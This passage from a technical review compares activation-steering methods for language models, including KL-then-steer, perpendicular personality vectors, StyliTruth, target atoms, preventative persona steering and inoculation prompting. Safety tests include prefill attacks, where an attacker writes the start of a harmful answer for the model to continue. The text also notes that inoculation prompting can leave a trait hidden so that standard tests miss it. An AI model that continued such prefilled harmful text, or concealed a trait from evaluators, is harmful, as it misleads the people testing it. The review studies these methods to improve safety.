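The helpfulness test was MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The safety test was a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer and the model continues it.

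| Llama 2 7B | Prefill attacks that succeeded (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 92 | 6.53 |
| Strong steering | 74 | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer, strong steering | 74 | 5.17 |
| Fine-tuning for safety | 78 | 6.43 |
| Prompt urging caution, version 1 | 90 | 3.54 |
| Prompt urging caution, version 2 | 88 | 4.44 |

At equal safety, the training reduced the loss of helpfulness by about a quarter, from 1.86 points to 1.36. Fine-tuning reduced helpfulness by only 0.10 points and was nearly as safe; the difference was two attacks out of 50, which is too small to matter. The cautious prompts did badly because they made the model refuse too many ordinary requests. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is useful as an addition to fine-tuning, not a replacement for it.

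They also tried steering only when a classifier flagged a request as unsafe. A simple probe wrongly flagged 20% of the MT-Bench requests, which are harmless. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier slightly larger than the model itself, flagged none of them. Using Llama Guard 2 to decide when to steer the original model worked about as well as KL-then-steer applied to every request. An engineer who can run a good classifier alongside the model may therefore not need KL-then-steer's special training.

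These 2024 experiments used a model that is now old, but they remain useful because they compare steering with both prompting and fine-tuning, which most later work on narrowing the edit doesn't do.

### Removing the overlap between vectors

If the vector v for one trait overlaps with the vector u for another, an engineer can make v perpendicular to u by applying the ablation formula to the steering vector itself:

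v′ = v − ((v · u) / (u · u)) u

Personality traits are a natural test because their vectors overlap a lot. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports a cosine of 0.682 between the vectors for extraversion and openness. If both have length 1, removing the openness component from the extraversion vector shortens it to √(1 − 0.682²) = 0.73 and turns it by 43 degrees, which is a large change. In that paper, making all the trait vectors perpendicular to each other substantially weakened steering.

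Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether perpendicular vectors stop traits from affecting each other. They steered two 8-billion-parameter chat models, one from the Llama 3 family and one from Mistral, on the Big Five traits that psychologists use to describe personality. GPT-4o-mini rated the models' answers to interview questions from 1 to 5 on all five traits. They measured each vector's effect as the difference in ratings between steering up and steering down.

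The table shows the results for Llama with the original vectors and with vectors that Bhandari and colleagues made fully perpendicular to each other.

| Steered trait | Change in that trait | Largest change in another trait |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 → 2.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 → 2.9 | 2.9 → 2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 → 3.0 | 3.1 → 2.5 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 → 3.7 | 2.8 → 3.1 |
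| Neuroticism | 3.1 → 3.2 | 3.1 → 3.1 |

The figures for other traits are absolute values. On average, the largest side effect fell by 7% in Llama and by about 15% in the Mistral model. In Llama, it was still almost as large as the intended effect. Steering the Mistral model for neuroticism with the perpendicular vector hardly changed neuroticism but lowered extraversion by about a point.

There are two theoretical reasons to expect nearly perpendicular steering vectors to interfere with each other. Later layers can create new interactions, and the direction the model uses to read a trait may differ from the vector that steers it. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found this interference in a larger model, where the vectors for traits such as autonomy and persistence had cosines of at most 0.086 but still affected each other's behaviour.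 The overlap between two vectors also depends on the layer. According to *ORBIT* (2026), they can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector for formality, politeness or sentiment barely changed its effect. Vectors with nearly the same effect can therefore make different angles with a third vector, which gives an engineer some choice over that angle.

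Part of the interference may come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Like a human reader, it might rate a curious, enthusiastic answer as friendly and calm too. Bhandari and colleagues didn't check its ratings against human ones. They also didn't prompt the models to show each trait, so we can't tell whether a model prompted to be open would become just as agreeable.

Making the vectors perpendicular reportedly lowered fluency. Fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when openness was steered up, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when it was steered down. But the 5.0 and 3.8 figures come from an earlier paper, so differences between the two experiments may explain some of the fall.

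*PERSONA* (2026) reports a smaller side effect. Steering for nervousness changed carelessness, a correlated trait, by only 18% as much as it changed nervousness. The two results are compatible because this figure covers one pair of traits, while Bhandari and colleagues report the largest of four side effects. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the vectors one after another, which greatly reduces their overlap and keeps the text coherent when several traits are steered at once.

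### Keeping style apart from truth

Users of a product that answers questions in the style of Shakespeare would still want the answers to be true. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *StyliTruth*, found that steering for style badly damages truthfulness. They steered Qwen 1.5 14B towards the style of Shakespeare in English and of the classical novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* in Chinese, then asked it TruthfulQA questions.

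As in inference-time intervention, probes determine which attention heads to steer, here with one list for style and another for truth. Some heads are on both lists. In these, the method does the following:

1. It finds the main directions in which stylised and ordinary answers differ.
2. It removes these directions from the differences between true and false answers.
3. It finds the main directions in what is left, and uses them to steer for truth.

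The method then steers for style and truth together. It adjusts the strength at each token, steering more strongly when the activation is far from the average for stylised or true answers.

This procedure protects the style from the truth edit, but it leaves the style directions unchanged, so adding them still disturbs any truth direction they overlap with. The method compensates by pushing towards truth along the directions that remain.

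| Steering method | True and informative, Shakespeare (%) | True and informative, *Red Chamber* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention | 19.4 | 9.7 |
| DRESS, an earlier style method | 33.3 | 30.6 |
| StyliTruth | 38.9 | 50.0 |

In the Chinese test, a version with no steering directions, which should be the same as no steering, scored 68.1%. Relative to that score, DRESS lost about 38 points and StyliTruth about 18, roughly half as many.

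The separation is only part of the reason. When Shen and colleagues removed it, the Chinese score fell from 50.0% to 31.9%. When they kept it but used the same strength for every token, the score fell from 50.0% to 20.2%.

Every score in the main comparison is a multiple of 1/72, so the test probably had only 72 questions. If so, StyliTruth leads DRESS by four answers in the Shakespeare test and by 14 in the Chinese test, and the larger lead is harder to attribute to chance. One of the paper's examples of good answers contains the claim, in Shakespearean English, that medieval scholars generally believed the Earth was flat, which is one of the misconceptions TruthfulQA was designed to test for.

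The obvious alternative to steering is to ask the model to answer in the style of Shakespeare. Shen and colleagues tested a prompt converted into a steering vector, but they don't report results for an ordinary prompt or a fine-tuned model. They measured side effects only on truthfulness, informativeness and text quality.

### Steering with finer components

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) use an SAE to filter out what a difference in means picks up besides the target. Their method, Steering Target Atoms, converts the activations for safe and unsafe answers into SAE features, which they call atoms. It keeps only the features that are active both more strongly and more often in the safe answers, then converts these back into one steering vector. Zhao and colleagues use a similar idea to clean up their vectors.

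The selection isn't very strict. In the main experiment, the cut-off for each measure was the top 35%, so the vector could still contain a large share of the SAE's dictionary.

Wang and colleagues compared this vector with a difference-in-means vector of the same length. They measured safety on two sets of prompts that provoke harmful text, and mathematical ability on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

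| Model | Measure | No steering (%) | Difference in means (%) | Target atoms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Safety | 83.9 | 95.1 | 97.6 |
| | Mathematics | 75.7 | 75.2 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | Safety | 60.0 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| | Mathematics | 67.6 | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety | 59.1 | 70.7 | 72.2 |
| | Mathematics | 44.0 | 44.4 | 39.4 |

Target atoms made all three models slightly safer than the difference in means did, but they also lowered the mathematics score by 3 to 5 points more. One would hope for a smaller drop from a more precise edit. Wang and colleagues call the side effects minor, based on an average of mathematics, MMLU and fluency scores. Fluency scores are on a much smaller scale, at about 4 to 5, so including them makes a fall in mathematics look smaller.

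The comparison is a little unfair to target atoms because two vectors of the same length don't necessarily have the same effect. Weaker steering with target atoms might have matched the safety of the difference in means with less harm to mathematical performance.

Two prompts asking for safe behaviour improved safety less than either kind of steering did. On the chat version of Gemma, the prompts raised the safety score to 88.6% and 87.2%, while the mathematics score fell by less than a point. The main comparison doesn't include a fine-tuned model.

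### Moving the intervention into training

In 2025, researchers working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors, directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. They compute each vector as a difference in means, and an engineer can subtract it while the model is running, as in ordinary steering. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tested vectors for 53 traits and found that exaggerated and undesirable styles were the easiest to increase, while steering a Qwen model to be more respectful did not increase that trait.

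Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model only during fine-tuning. Suppose the training answers correspond to a hallucination reading of 5 and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the reading reaches 5. If the engineer adds a vector worth 4, the reading is already 5, so training doesn't change the weights to raise it. When the engineer removes the vector after training, the reading returns to 1.

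The developers tested this by training Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its original training. New facts are a hard case because the model has little basis for distinguishing a true statement absent from its earlier training from an invented one. Training it on many such facts could therefore make it more likely to fabricate others.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | Accuracy on the new facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6 |
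| After fine-tuning | 93 |
| After fine-tuning, with ordinary steering against hallucination | 37 |
| After fine-tuning with preventative steering | 79 |

Ordinary and preventative steering both brought hallucination back to its original level. Ordinary steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 56 points and substantially lowered MMLU scores, while preventative steering lowered accuracy by 14 points and left MMLU almost unchanged. Preventative steering did much less damage, but the model still forgot about one new fact in seven.

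The developers also used preventative steering on harmless training data, which wouldn't have produced the traits anyway. Sycophancy and hallucination fell below their original levels, to about zero, because training offset the vector. In the example above, if the training answers correspond to a reading of 1 and the vector raises the model's reading to 5, training has to lower it by 4, which leaves it at −3 once the vector is removed. MMLU scores again hardly changed, but the developers didn't test other behaviours.

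In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination and used preventative steering at one layer. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering (%) | With the strongest steering (%) | Hallucination score with the strongest steering (%) |
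|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The side effect on refusal was much larger than the intended effect on hallucination. Most of the side effect appeared at steering strengths where the hallucination score was still above 96%. MMLU and coherence scores changed little, so they did not reveal it.

In this case the side effect made the models safer. Most likely, as Tang and colleagues suggest, the hallucination data had weakened refusal and the vector counteracted the damage. After Llama was fine-tuned on the hallucination data, 61% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on data that encourages sycophancy.

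Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen 2.5 14B, the success rate stayed at 48% on HarmBench but fell from 67% to 61% on a second benchmark. On a third, XSTest, the model's compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%, so a developer who used only HarmBench would have missed both changes.

Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise, but the fall from 91% to 6% is too large to be. The experiment also doesn't show whether preventative steering disturbs refusal more or less than ordinary steering. Tang and colleagues also ran ordinary steering, but measured only its effect on the trait and on coherence. They applied it to the original models rather than the fine-tuned ones, so they never tested the two methods on the same problem.

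Preventative steering also produces a new set of weights, so an operator can't turn it off or adjust it between requests.

Unlike most of the others, this method has a close equivalent that uses prompts. In inoculation prompting, the engineer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and then removes the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that knowledge scores were about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The models gave slightly more harmful answers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

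Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting in nine set-ups where the training data contained one wanted and one unwanted trait. Neither was clearly better overall. Preventative steering had an advantage when a prompt couldn't produce the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to write hate speech. It did well in two of three such cases, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. A third approach, which replaces the steering vector with a small set of trained weights and discards them after training, did best on average, but the uncertainty was too large for a firm ranking.

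Inoculation prompting can also hide a trait instead of removing it. Riché and colleagues found that the trait came back when a prompt shared keywords with the training instruction, copied its structure, or even contained the opposite instruction. Standard tests would miss this because they don't include such prompts.

### Removed, reduced or moved

None of these methods has clearly removed a side effect. Conditional steering comes closest, because it leaves the model unchanged whenever the switch stays off. For each method, the table lists what happened to the side effect it was meant to limit and which comparisons are missing from the experiments above.

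| Method | Known side effect | Other behaviour | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering | Almost gone on plainly harmless prompts | Disguised requests untested | Fine-tuning the same models to refuse |
| KL-then-steer | Loss of helpfulness about a quarter smaller | Few other behaviours measured | A current model |
| Perpendicular vectors | 7–15% smaller | Fluency may fall | A prompt asking for the same trait |
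| StyliTruth | About half as large in Chinese | Refusal and general knowledge untested | An ordinary style prompt; fine-tuning |
| Target atoms | Larger loss in mathematics than with ordinary steering | Other side effects largely untested | Fine-tuning; steering of equal effect |
| Preventative steering | Loss of new facts cut from 56 points to 14 | Large changes in refusal | Refusal under ordinary steering and inoculation prompting |

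Preventative steering is the clearest case of a side effect that the original tests didn't measure. It is also the only one of the six that a separate team has audited on several safety benchmarks, so the others may look better partly because fewer people have checked them.

The missing comparisons matter because changing a vector's geometry may not be enough to match prompting. Yang and colleagues found that training-free steering methods generally had a worse balance of intended and unintended effects than either prompting or methods trained on examples. Perpendicular vectors, StyliTruth and target atoms are all training-free.
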